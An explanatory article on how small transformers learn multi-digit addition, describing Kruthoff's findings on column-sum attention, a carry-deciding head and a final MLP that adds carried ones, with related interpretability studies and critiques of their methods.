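# How transformers implement carrying in multi-digit addition

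## Column sums, carries and the networks trained to add

Transformers can learn to add whole numbers from examples alone. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained small transformers on three-digit sums and found that different parts of the network perform different steps of the schoolbook procedure. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, an attention head in the second layer helps determine which columns need a carried one, and the last block of neurons adds it.

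Addition is convenient to study because researchers can write down the procedure before looking for it in a network. Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed* that researchers can rarely specify language and vision tasks precisely enough to say what algorithm a network might be running.

### Carrying by hand

The sums 345 + 157 = 502 and 345 + 154 = 499 differ in only one input digit, but their answers differ in every digit. In the first sum, the units add to 12, so the answer's units digit is 2 and a 1 carries to the tens. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add to 9, and the carry makes that 10, so the tens digit is 0 and another 1 carries to the hundreds, where 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. In the second sum, the units add to only 9, so nothing carries and the column sums 4, 9 and 9 are the digits of the answer.

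A column sum is the sum of the two digits in a column, excluding any carry from the right. The two examples have the same column sums in the tens (9) and the hundreds (4), but their answers differ in both places. A column sum of ten or more always sends a one to the left, and a column sum of eight or less never does. A column sum of exactly nine sends a one only if it receives one, so the tens column passes a carry to the hundreds in only one of the examples. A carry that travels through one or more columns that sum to nine is called a carry chain.

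Kruthoff divides the procedure into four steps:

1. Add the two digits in each column.
2. Test whether each column sum reaches ten.
3. Find the columns where a one must be added.
4. Add it.

For 345 + 157, step 1 gives column sums of 4, 9 and 12. Only the last reaches ten. Step 3 then has to mark both the tens and the hundreds, and step 4 turns 4, 9, 2 into 5, 0, 2.

A column sum of nine complicates step 3. We number the columns from the left, so that column 0 is the hundreds and column 2 the units, and write *s*ᵢ for the sum of the two digits in column *i*. The tens column receives a carry if *s*₂ ≥ 10. The hundreds column receives one if *s*₁ ≥ 10, or if *s*₁ = 9 and *s*₂ ≥ 10. So the hundreds digit of the answer can depend on all six digits of the input.

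Steps 2 and 4 concern one column at a time. Step 1 needs the two digits of a column, which are in different numbers, and step 3 needs information from the columns further to the right. Any network that follows the procedure therefore has to combine information from separate positions twice.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. In Kruthoff's networks each digit and symbol is a separate token, whereas ordinary language models use words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates the vector at each position layer by layer. Each layer applies attention and then an MLP.

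An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the vectors at some positions and writing to the vector at another. To update position *i*, the head compares the vector there with the vector at each position *j* it can attend to, and converts the resulting scores into weights α*ᵢⱼ* that add up to one. It then writes the weighted sum Σ*ⱼ* α*ᵢⱼ* **v***ⱼ* to position *i*, where **v***ⱼ* is a transformed copy of the vector at *j* (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the head effectively copies from that position. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern. A layer usually has several heads running in parallel, each with its own pattern.

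The MLP (multilayer perceptron, which Jurafsky and Martin call the feedforward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are its neurons. Setting negatives to zero lets the MLP respond differently above and below a threshold, as a test like "ten or more" requires.

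Each half adds its output to the vector it works on, which a skip connection carries past it unchanged. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Later parts read from this stream, as does the final step that turns the vector into a predicted token.

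Attention heads and the skip connection suit column addition fairly well. If the model is adding 345 and 157, a head at the 4 of 345 can put its weight on the 5 of 157. The head then adds a transformed copy of the 5's vector to the 4's own vector, which the skip connection preserves, so the residual stream at that position holds the sum of the two vectors. One head can do this for all three columns in parallel. The digit pairs then form a diagonal on the grid of attention weights, which Kruthoff calls a staircase pattern.

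This gives the network a sum of vectors rather than a sum of numbers. Kruthoff calls it naive addition because 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 give different vectors, although both column sums are 3. The rest of the network has to map such vectors to the same column sum.

Transformers also differ in which positions can attend to each other. Every position in an encoder-only model can attend to all the others, while a position in a decoder-only model can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Decoder-only models write their output one token at a time from left to right. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes left-to-right models as the most common language models in use. Kruthoff's main experiments use encoder-only models, which produce all three digits of the answer at once. A person adding on paper starts with the units because the carries run from right to left, but these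 models cannot use the finished tens digit to produce the hundreds digit.

### The sums and the training

For the first example, the input is 345+157===, which is ten tokens from a vocabulary of twelve (the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign). Positions are numbered from the left, starting at 0, so the first number occupies positions 0 to 2 and the second occupies 4 to 6. The network outputs its answer at the three equals signs, with the hundreds digit at position 7, the tens at 8 and the units at 9.

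The dataset consists of all 500,500 ordered pairs of non-negative integers whose sum is below 1000. This limit keeps every answer to at most three digits, so the hundreds column never produces a carry. Kruthoff trained on a random 30% of the pairs (150,150 sums) and tested on the rest. Since the pairs are ordered, 345 + 157 and 157 + 345 count as two examples, and about 30% of the test sums appear in the training set in reverse order. The other 70% appear there in neither order, so simple recall of stored answers can't explain the perfect test scores that all the two-layer models achieved.

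Those models are tiny compared with language models, with 128-entry vectors, two heads per layer and 128 neurons per MLP. Kruthoff trained six copies from different random starting weights, each for 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training sums), with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Using six copies reduces the risk of drawing conclusions from one unusual network, and many of the reported figures are averages over all six.

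Kruthoff also sorted the sums into five classes by where the carries fall.

| Class | Kruthoff's label | Example | Column sums | Where a carried one lands | Share of all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | NC | 345 + 154 = 499 | 4, 9, 9 | nowhere | 33.2% |
| Carry out of the tens | C@1 | 345 + 172 = 517 | 4, 11, 7 | position 7 | 22.3% |
| Carry out of the units | C@2 | 345 + 127 = 472 | 4, 6, 12 | position 8 | 22.3% |
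| Both | C all | 345 + 178 = 523 | 4, 11, 13 | positions 7 and 8 | 18.2% |
| Carry through a nine | C all con. | 345 + 157 = 502 | 4, 9, 12 | positions 7 and 8 | 4.0% |

The shares follow from counting digit pairs. Of the hundred possible pairs, 45 sum to ten or more, 10 to exactly nine and 45 to eight or less. A carry through a nine needs a pair from the first group in the units, one from the second in the tens and one from the third in the hundreds (to keep the total below 1000), which makes 45 × 10 × 45 = 20,250 sums. A network that got all of them wrong could still score 96% overall, so it matters that Kruthoff scores each class separately.

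The last two classes need a carried one at the same two positions, but the tens column reaches ten by itself in 345 + 178 and only with the carry from the units in 345 + 157. Position 9, the units digit, never receives a carried one, so it is a useful control. Damage that affects only carrying should leave it unchanged. Three-digit sums cannot test long carry chains, because a carry can pass through at most one column that sums to nine before it reaches the hundreds.

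### Ablation, principal components and patching

Kruthoff first used ablation to find out what each part of a trained network does. Ablation means switching off one part, here by setting its output to zero, and running the sums again. If accuracy at some position collapses, the network needed that part. The collapse alone doesn't show what the part did, because a network gives wrong answers whether it has lost its column sums or only its carries.

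Corrected accuracy, the share of answer digits that become right once a missing one is added or a surplus one subtracted, separates the two cases. If a damaged network answers 492 to 345 + 157, two of the three digits are wrong, but adding one to each of them, with 9 rolling over to 0, gives the correct 502. The network got the column sums right and missed only the carries. An answer of 599 to 345 + 154 would show the opposite fault, a surplus carry in the hundreds. When ordinary and corrected accuracy add up to 1, every wrong digit is off by exactly one missing or surplus carry. A network guessing digits at random would score about 0.1 on each measure.

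Zeroing a head's output can overstate the head's importance, because the rest of the network may never receive zeros in normal operation, and some of the damage would then come from the unfamiliar input. Replacing the output with its average over the dataset lowers that risk, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains, but Kruthoff used zeros. Ablation can also understate a part's importance, since removing one of two parts that can each do a job alone changes little. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe backup heads in language models that take over when the usual head is removed.

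Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for much of this apparent repair. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and gradually weakened the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict instead of deleting them. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 changed their contribution in a nearly straight line as the signal weakened. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which oppose the main signal less as it weakens. Deleting the signal therefore removes that opposition too, which makes the deleted part look less important than it was.

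A two-layer network has fewer later components that could compensate for an ablation. Only a normalising step and the final readout follow the last MLP, and a second-layer head has only that MLP between it and these steps. Ablation scores for the last MLP should therefore be easier to trust than scores for the heads, since another head may already have been doing part of the ablated head's job.

Kruthoff's other method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Kruthoff ran 20,000 random sums through a network, collected the vectors after each attention block and each MLP, and plotted them along the first two of these directions, coloured by class or by digit. If the sums that need a carried 1 at some position form a separate group, information about the carry is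 present at that point in the network.

The absence of such a group would be much weaker evidence than its presence. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two features of its input perfectly, one simple and one highly nonlinear. The simple feature accounted for over half of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the nonlinear one for about 5%, and a plot of the leading directions showed clear clusters only for the simple feature. Even when a group is visible, later parts of the network may ignore the information it reflects.

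Activation patching can check this by replacing an internal value with the value from another input and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. If some vector encodes that the units digits sum to ten or more, copying it from the run on 345 + 157 into the run on 345 + 154 should make the model wrongly carry a one into the tens column.

Kruthoff didn't use patching, but a later experiment on a different arithmetic task gives some idea of what it can add. Darade and Thorat trained transformers to convert a number to another base and report one requested digit. The textbook solution divides the number by a power of the base. A simple linear readout could recover that quotient almost perfectly from the network's vectors at the token for the requested digit position, so it looked like an intermediate step. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with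 values from other runs. Values from a run with a different number or base never changed the answer, although either would have changed the quotient. Values from a run that requested a different digit position switched the answer to the other run's in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions were therefore using only the requested digit position from that token, even though the quotient could also be recovered there.

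## How a two-layer transformer adds the digits and carries the one

### What one layer learns

Kruthoff also trained one-layer networks on these sums. They did not reach perfect accuracy, but they show how column addition begins. Partway through training, a staircase pattern suddenly appears at the second and third answer positions, and the loss (the error that training reduces) drops at the same time. This change occurred in all six runs, though it can happen at different times in the two heads.

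Once the staircase pattern has formed, a head at position 8 (the answer's tens digit) puts its attention weight on the 4 and the 5 in the tens column of 345 + 157. If it splits the weight evenly, position 8 receives half of each digit's vector, or half the naive sum. A head without this pattern mixes in digits from other columns.

The timing suggests that the new attention pattern causes the improvement. Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this idea in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* by intervening in training. Their main task resembles column addition. A one-layer network reads a list of numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17, so nearly every output has two correct positions to attend to. The network learned faster when they multiplied the attention on those positions by ten from the start, and much more slowly when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. Giving a new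 network the attention and embedding weights of a trained one removed the long plateau before the drop in loss, while giving it a trained MLP made little difference. Learning was also abrupt when they trained networks to add numbers of up to four digits. In their main task, though, attention shifted gradually towards the right positions while the loss was still nearly flat, whereas Kruthoff describes a sudden change in the attention pattern.

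The carrying procedure combines information from separate positions twice, but a one-layer network has only one attention step. Its single MLP must therefore compute the column sum, the carry and the final digit from one mixture of digits.

Kruthoff's PCA plots suggest that the one-layer networks don't separate out the carry. After the attention step, the sums fall roughly into two groups, depending on whether the column at that position reaches ten. Within each group they follow the order of the answer digits from 0 to 9, although the training data doesn't mark the digits as ordered. But the sums never group by whether they need a carried one, and Kruthoff concludes that these networks do not implement the carrying procedure. The plots alone don't settle this, because they show only the two leading directions and could miss a carry signal. The networks' imperfect accuracy is consistent with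 Kruthoff's conclusion, though.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes another one-layer network with a related weakness. It reached 99% accuracy and could carry from one column to the next, but it gave 0901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446. The carry from the units reached the tens column, whose digits add to nine, but did not continue to the hundreds.

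### The first layer adds the columns

The two-layer networks formed the staircase quickly, without a comparable jump during training. In the run whose attention patterns Kruthoff plots, the two digits of each column attend to each other in the first layer.

Adding the two digits' vectors also depends on the skip connection. When Kruthoff removed the information it passes on, average accuracy over the six runs fell to 0.13, barely better than guessing digits. This test is imprecise because it deletes everything that later parts would have read from the original vectors, but it shows that the heads can't add the vectors on their own.

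In the PCA plots for the first layer, the leading direction already separates column sums of ten or more from smaller ones after the attention step. The MLP tightens these groups, and in the tens and units the second direction now separates the columns that add to exactly nine. For 345 + 157, the units column (12) is in the group of ten or more, the hundreds column (4) is in the group below ten, and the tens column (9) is in a separate group.

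Kruthoff attributes the separate group of nines to the fact that two digits can never add to 19. A column sum ending in 2 can be 2 or 12, but one ending in 9 can only be 9, so it never produces a carry by itself. Nine is also the only column sum whose carry depends on the column to its right, which is a more direct explanation for the separate group. Quirke and colleagues found the same three groups (eight or less, exactly nine, ten or more) in a network trained on five-digit addition. Kruthoff did not test whether the second layer uses the separate group of nines.

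### The second layer's attention finds where a one belongs

The second layer moves this information to the three answer positions. In the plotted run, one head brings each answer position information from the column to its right. For 345 + 172 = 517, this head makes position 7, the hundreds digit, attend to positions 1 and 5, which hold the tens column's sum of 11. The other head and the skip connection supply information from each answer position's own column.

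A carry through a nine is harder. In 345 + 157 the tens digits sum to nine, so position 7 also needs information about the units. Kruthoff notes that the attention pattern differs between the classes of sums as expected, but does not trace how this carry reaches the hundreds.

The PCA plots show that the carried one reaches the positions that need it after the second layer's attention. At position 7, the leading direction then separates the sums that need a carried one there from those that don't. Sums like 345 + 157 fall on the same side as 345 + 172 and 345 + 178, even though their tens digits add to only nine. The split therefore reflects the carry itself, not just whether the neighbouring column's digits add to ten or more. Position 8 shows the same kind of split. Position 9 never needs a carried one, and its sums keep the grouping they had after the first layer. In some cases the carry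 appeared along a lower-ranked direction instead of one of the first two.

Kruthoff then removed the second-layer heads one at a time. In every run, one head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, mattered more than the other. The table gives the average accuracy over the six runs at positions 7 and 8 after removing either this head or the final MLP.

| Class of sum | Position | Needs a carried one? | Accuracy without the decision head | Accuracy without the final MLP |
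|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 7 | no | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| No carry | 8 | no | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Carry out of the tens | 8 | no | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Carry out of the units | 7 | no | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Carry out of the tens | 7 | yes | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Carry out of the units | 8 | yes | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Both | 7 | yes | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Both | 8 | yes | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Carry through a nine | 7 | yes | 1.0 | 0.12 |
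| Carry through a nine | 8 | yes | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In every row, ordinary and corrected accuracy add up to 1, so every wrong digit is off by exactly one. Removing the decision head leaves accuracy at position 9 at 1.0 in every class. The model still adds the digits in each column correctly and makes mistakes only in placing the carried ones.

Without the decision head, the networks still add a one everywhere it belongs, but they also add it in many places where it doesn't. Removing the head therefore biases them towards carrying, though that bias may partly come from setting the head's output to zero instead of its average. Kruthoff takes the scores of 1.0 to mean that the damaged network remains very confident about where a one belongs. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a network that added a one everywhere would also score 1.0 in those rows.

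The scores near one half are averages over six runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so they may not support Kruthoff's reading that the network has become unsure. Three runs at 0.12 and three at 0.88 would give the same average and standard deviation, yet half the networks would nearly always add a surplus one and the other half would rarely do so.

Some information about the neighbouring column must also reach the answer by another route. Sums like 345 + 172 and 345 + 178 differ only in whether the units reach ten. If removing the decision head cut off all information about the units, the networks would add a one at position 8 equally often for both kinds of sum. Instead, with the head removed, they add it on average to all the sums that need it and to about half of those that don't. Kruthoff also says that the path through this head is typically not the only one.

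The best evidence for the head's role comes from combining ablation with PCA. After Kruthoff removed the decision head, sums that need a carried one overlapped in the PCA plot with sums that don't. At position 8, sums like 345 + 172 overlapped with sums like 345 + 178, which would explain why the model added an unneeded one to the former. Removing the other head changed the details of the plot, but the groups stayed separate.

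This step doesn't always happen in the second layer. In one run trained on 10% of the sums instead of 30%, the first layer's attention already brought in information from the neighbouring column. The second layer's attention did not sort the sums by carry, but the final MLP still added the one.

### The final MLP adds it

Removing the final MLP has nearly the opposite effect. Accuracy stays at 0.89 or higher where no carry is due, but falls to 0.14 or lower where one is. Corrected accuracy in the rows with a carry due is at least 0.86, so the networks compute the column sums correctly but fail to add the carry. For 345 + 157, the usual output becomes 492 instead of 502.

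The separation is not perfect. Without the final MLP, the networks still correctly predict up to 14% of the digits that need a carry, and they wrongly add one to up to 11% of those that don't. Even at position 9, accuracy drops slightly, to between 0.96 and 0.99. When Kruthoff turned off weight decay, removing the whole final MLP cleanly eliminated carrying in only one of the six runs. In the others, Kruthoff had to pick out individual neurons.

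PCA shows that before the MLP, the vectors for different sums at positions 7 and 8 group by whether the sums need a carried one, and after it they group by the answer digit. The sums 345 + 157 and 301 + 201 both equal 502, but only the first needs carries, so their vectors have to start apart and end up close together.

Kruthoff measured this by taking sums with the same answer and comparing how much the similarity between their vectors varied before and after the MLP. A ratio below 1 means the MLP drew the vectors together. The ratio averaged 0.42 at position 7, 0.13 at position 8 and 0.28 at position 9. Kruthoff counts this as evidence for carrying, but position 9 never receives a carried one, and the MLP draws its vectors together more than those at position 7. The MLP must therefore also remove other differences, perhaps including the difference between column sums of 2 and 12, which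 both leave a 2. The ablation scores are better evidence that the MLP carries the one.

In one network, Kruthoff found that the digits at position 8 formed a pentagon just before the final MLP. Digits five apart, such as 0 and 5, shared a corner, and the pentagon was rotated by one corner for sums that needed a carried one.

### How many neurons carry?

Kruthoff next looked for the neurons in the final MLP that do the carrying, selecting those with higher activation on sums that need a carry than on sums that don't. In the main network, about 86 of the 128 neurons met this criterion. Removing them stopped the network from carrying. Accuracy was 0 wherever a one had to be carried and 1 everywhere else, and adding the missing one corrected every error.

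| Neurons in the final MLP | Share of sums used in training | Weight decay | Carry neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 30% | 0.2 | about 86 | 67% |
| 512 | 20% | 1.0 | about 282 | 55% |
| 1,024 | 30% | 0.2 | about 650 | 63% |

The selected neurons make up more than half the layer, so it is hard to call them dedicated to carrying. The rule is also loose, because even a neuron that has nothing to do with carrying will be slightly more active on one kind of sum than the other, and about half of such neurons will be more active on sums with a carry. The rule would therefore select about half the neurons in a layer that had nothing to do with carrying, and the actual counts are not far above that.

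The effect of removing the neurons is more informative than their number. In most of the networks with 1,024 neurons, removing the whole final MLP harmed accuracy on all kinds of sums, yet Kruthoff could still identify a subset relevant to carrying. In the 512-neuron network, removing the 282 neurons left accuracy at 1.0 where no carry was needed and cut it to between 0.03 and 0.23 where one was. These neurons clearly matter more for carrying than for the rest of the sum. But Kruthoff doesn't report removing random sets of the same size or searching for the smallest set with the same effect, so carrying could require far fewer neurons. The rule can also miss neurons that contribute to carrying. In networks trained on 10% of the sums, removing about 64 selected neurons only reduced accuracy on carries to 0.57.

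Kruthoff used a different method, applying singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a matrix, to the weights that feed into the neurons. Neurons at one end of the leading direction are mostly active when a position needs a carried one, and those at the other end when it doesn't. A neuron's place along this direction indicates how important it is for carrying, so the layer may have no sharp border between carry neurons and the rest.

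The final MLP begins to carry the one fairly early in training. Kruthoff removed this MLP from the network as it stood after each epoch and measured the accuracy in each class, then correlated these scores with those expected from a network that adds columns perfectly but never carries. The correlation begins to rise at a kink in the test loss, after which the loss falls for a long time at a nearly constant exponential rate. By the end of training, the correlation is 0.98. Kruthoff did not intervene to check whether the MLP's new role causes the kink.

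### Comparison with a full adder

Kruthoff compares the two-layer network to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds one column of two binary numbers. Its inputs are the two digits *a* and *b* and the carry *c*ᵢₙ from the column to the right. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. The circuit computes

*s*′ = *a* XOR *b*

*s* = *s*′ XOR *c*ᵢₙ

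*c*ₒᵤₜ = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*s*′ AND *c*ᵢₙ)

Here *s*′ is the column's digit before any carry, *s* is the final digit, and *c*ₒᵤₜ is the carry for the next column. When *s*′ is 1, the column produces a carry only if it receives one, like a decimal column whose digits sum to nine.

The first layer corresponds to the gates that take *a* and *b* directly, since it produces the column's digit and tests whether the column creates a carry. The second layer's attention corresponds to the part that passes carries to the next column. The final MLP corresponds to the second XOR gate, which combines the carry with *s*′. Removing this MLP is like replacing that gate with a plain wire from *s*′ to *s*. The circuit then outputs the column's digit without the carry, as the network does when it answers 492 without its final MLP.

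For the decision head, Kruthoff suggests a leaky XOR gate that outputs 1 whenever either input is 1 and sometimes when both are 0. This fits less well, because the second gate should output 0 when *s*′ and the carry are both 1. The measurements would better match a fault in the carry wire that sometimes sets *c*ᵢₙ to 1 when no carry is due, but never to 0 when one is.

The network also differs from a chain of full adders in its timing. In the chain, each column waits for the carry from the column to its right, whereas the network produces all three digits in a single pass. This is more like a carry-lookahead adder, a faster circuit that first marks which columns create a carry by themselves and which would pass one on, then combines these marks to find the carries without waiting for each column in turn. In decimal addition, a column creates a carry if its digits add to ten or more and passes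 one on if they add to nine. The first layer of Kruthoff's networks separates both kinds of column from the rest.

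## Other small models, long carry chains and longer numbers

### Four digits, left-to-right models and a third layer

The circuit described so far comes from two-layer, encoder-only networks that add three-digit numbers. Kruthoff varied the depth, architecture and number length in turn, and the division of labour remained after most of the changes.

In the one run that Kruthoff analysed, a network of the same size reached perfect accuracy on four-digit addition, even though its training set, 30% of the about 50 million possible sums, had far more examples than the network has weights. The staircase and the decision head both reappeared. Removing the final MLP left every digit that needed a carried one exactly one too low. The results were less clear in the thousands column, where PCA grouped the sums that need a carried one but didn't separate them cleanly from the rest. A carry can reach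 that column through two columns whose digits add to nine, as in 1345 + 2657 = 4002, but such sums make up only 0.4% of the total.

Decoder-only models have to add the digits in a different place, at the positions of the second number. In 345+157=, the 3 can't attend to the 1 because the 1 comes later, so the digits of the second number attend back to those of the first. The second layer then passes the results to the answer. Its staircase attention pattern is shifted by one position because each position predicts the next token. One head brings information from the column to the right and acts as the decision head, while the other handles the current column. When Kruthoff removed the current-column head, accuracy on sums with a carry fell to 0.34.

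Adding a third layer makes the circuit harder to locate. The first layer still separates column sums of ten or more, with nines as a special case, but the second and third layers both sort the sums by whether they need a carried one. Removing any single head from these two layers had no significant effect. In some runs, the model added extra ones, the error that marks a missing decision head, only after Kruthoff removed all of the second layer's attention and one of the third layer's two heads.

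The final MLP's job is more stable. The table gives the accuracy in the hundreds and tens after its removal.

| Network | One decision head? | Accuracy where a one is due | Accuracy where none is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, encoder-only | yes | 0.00–0.14 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Two layers, decoder-only | yes | 0.00–0.30 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Three layers, encoder-only | no | 0.15–0.21, with one exception at 0.99 | 0.87–0.93 |

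The exception is a tens column that sums to nine and receives a carry. Without its final MLP, the three-layer network usually answers 345 + 157 with 402 instead of 502. Some earlier part of the network has already turned the 9 in the tens column into a 0, but the carried 1 has not been added to the hundreds digit.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, found an even larger contrast in two four-layer networks with one head per layer, both trained on two-digit sums. One was an ordinary transformer. In the other, every attention link had a gate that was either open or shut, and training penalised the expected number of open gates. The sparse network shows Kruthoff's two stages. In the first layer, each answer digit attends to the two digits in its column, and in the second it attends to the carry if there is one. The ordinary network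 also predicts the sums correctly, but its attention spreads information about each token over all positions.

This comparison uses attention patterns from a few sums and no ablations, so the ordinary network may compute the same column sums and carries in a scattered form. The penalty may also create the orderly structure rather than reveal it. When Draye and colleagues similarly sparsified attention in GPT-2, an early language model, only 40–50% of the heads most important for two language tasks stayed the same.

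Kruthoff's two-layer networks formed their staircases without such a penalty, so the clean circuit does not come only from sparse training. But carrying needs two attention steps, and a two-layer network has exactly two, so there is little room to spread the work. Even so, one of the runs on 10% of the sums fetched the neighbouring column's information in the first layer. Using two steps and adding the carried one late seem fairly robust in small networks, while having a single head decide where to carry looks more like a consequence of having few layers.

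### One layer and the second nine

Two random digits sum to nine one time in ten, so each extra column that sums to nine makes a carry chain ten times rarer. A carry from the units column passes through at least one such column in 4.5% of random sums, at least two in 0.45% and at least four in 0.0045%. A network can therefore score well on random sums without learning to handle long chains.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how far a one-layer decoder-only network gets. Theirs adds five-digit numbers with three heads, each of which reads a different column. To predict the hundreds digit, for example:

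- one head reads the hundreds column and supplies its sum without any carry (ten possible values);
- another reads the tens column and reports a carry, a nine or neither (three values);
- the last reads the units column and reports whether it produces a carry (two values).

The MLP then turns each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into an answer digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that it memorises all 60, though they did not test this. They tested the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. On sums without carries, replacing the head that reads the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

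Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to nine, but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, where the thousands digit depends on the units, three columns away.

A network with this limit should fail when a carry passes through two or more nines in a row, which happens in 1.35% of random five-digit sums. Quirke and colleagues later counted 12,621 errors in a million, or 1.26%, for a one-layer network of this design. The two rates are close enough to suggest that long chains account for most of the network's errors. Their example of 555 + 446 = 0901 is therefore puzzling. The carry stops after only one nine, whereas the three-column account predicts 0001, and a network that regularly failed at one nine would get about 17% of random sums wrong.

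Quirke and colleagues trained the one-layer network on a higher share of sums with carry chains, which made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Four or five heads didn't help either, nor did two layers with two heads. The smallest design that clearly improved on the one-layer network had two layers with three heads each.

A one-layer network may do better than this. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 random sums for a one-layer network with three heads, and 100% with four or more. It also argues that heads reading only three adjacent columns can't handle long chains. But about 135 of 10,000 random five-digit sums contain a carry through two or more nines, so a network that failed on all of them would score about 98.7%. The networks in the paper must have solved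 most of these sums, and the three-column account doesn't explain how.

### Three values for each column

To get reliable answers on long chains, Quirke and colleagues trained networks with two or more layers and changed the training data. They built 60% of the data around rare cases, for example by altering digits so that chosen columns summed to nine. Their best addition networks add numbers of up to 13 digits with fewer than ten errors per million sums.

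They derived a left-to-right algorithm from the internals of these networks. It first marks each column 1 if its sum is ten or more, 0 if eight or less, and U (uncertain) if exactly nine.

The units column is an exception. Nothing can carry into it, so a sum of nine there counts as 0.

A rule called TriAdd then combines the value X of one column with the value Y of the columns to its right:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise.

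In 345 + 157, the hundreds column has the value 0, the tens column U and the units column 1. The carry from the units goes directly into the tens digit, which is 9 + 1 = 10, written as 0. The carry into the hundreds is TriAdd(U, 1) = 1, so the hundreds digit is 4 + 1 = 5. In 345 + 154, the units sum to nine and have the value 0. The carry into the hundreds is then TriAdd(U, 0) = 0, so the hundreds digit is 4.

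Longer chains only need the same rule applied repeatedly, and the grouping doesn't affect the result. For columns X, Y and Z, TriAdd(TriAdd(X, Y), Z) equals TriAdd(X, TriAdd(Y, Z)). A decoder-only model can therefore start on the left and update its values as it reads more digits. In 345+157, the carry into the hundreds is still U after the model reads 345+15, and the final 7 makes it 1. A carry-lookahead adder combines its marks in the same way.

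A network may not use this algorithm even though it is correct, so Quirke and colleagues tested whether theirs did. They trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 met the accuracy standard of fewer than ten errors in a million. They then ran an automated search for nodes that could perform each step of the algorithm, where a node is one attention head or MLP at one token position. A node had to attend to the right digits, come after the nodes whose results it needs and cause the expected errors when removed. The search found the same basic steps in all 27 accurate networks trained on addition or both operations, although different heads performed them in different networks.

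Researchers who look for the parts of a particular algorithm might find them even in a network that works some other way. Quirke and colleagues therefore tested a five-digit network using only the 48 of its 152 nodes that were on their map. Replacing the outputs of the other nodes with averages preserved 0.94 of the original accuracy, while replacing them with outputs from other sums preserved 0.62. A random set of 48 nodes preserved none of it under either method. The mapped nodes account for most of the accuracy, but the drop to 0.62 means that wrong information from the remaining nodes can still disrupt the answer.

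The most direct evidence on long chains comes from activation patching in four models: a six-digit and an eight-digit model for addition, and one of each size for both addition and subtraction. Changing only the carry that determines a digit changed that digit and no others, while swapping activations between sums with the same carry left it unchanged. The last-layer MLPs combine the carry with the column sum at the answer positions. When Quirke and colleagues gradually moved the carry signal from one value to the other, the output switched abruptly, as expected for a carry that is either 0 or 1.

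The networks don't follow the algorithm's timing exactly. The algorithm settles every carry by the equals sign, but in the networks the settled carry appeared two tokens later with five or six digits and three tokens later with eight, when the model was using it to write the answer. Quirke and colleagues also could not show that any single head picks out the column that decides the carry. Kruthoff's account of 345 + 157 has a similar gap.

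Both studies find that MLPs in the last layer add the carried one. Removing Kruthoff's decision head has a large effect, whereas Quirke and colleagues found that no single node was necessary and that this redundancy grew with the number of digits. The two tests are not equivalent, because Kruthoff switched off a head at every position at once and a node covers only one position. The redundancy is real, though. In a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts, keeping only the mapped nodes preserved 0.89 of the accuracy on addition but about half or less on subtraction. Restoring roughly ten nodes, mainly last-layer heads, brought subtraction back to at least 0.94. The search had missed those heads because removing any one of them changed almost nothing.

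### From three digits to six

Carry chains are hard partly because they are rare in the training data. Longer numbers add columns that were never used in training. To test this, Kruthoff trained new two-layer networks on three-digit sums padded with zeros to six digits, then gave them real six-digit sums. The networks got only 10–15% right.

One of these networks solved about 20% of the six-digit sums at epoch 500, halfway through training, but only 2% at the end, at epoch 1,000. At epoch 500 its staircases covered all six columns, although the three on the left had contained only zeros in training. The network's position encoding may explain this, since it makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, and the two digits of a column are equally far apart in every column. With further training on three-digit sums, the attention patterns in the unused columns deteriorated.

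Training on a few longer sums can prevent this. Kruthoff added 100 random six-digit sums to the 150,150 three-digit ones, a technique known as priming, and accuracy on six-digit sums rose to 0.93. The staircases became clear in all six columns, and PCA again showed a split by column sum and then by carry. However, a first-layer head now gathered much of the information from neighbouring columns, and carrying in the three new columns depended on it.

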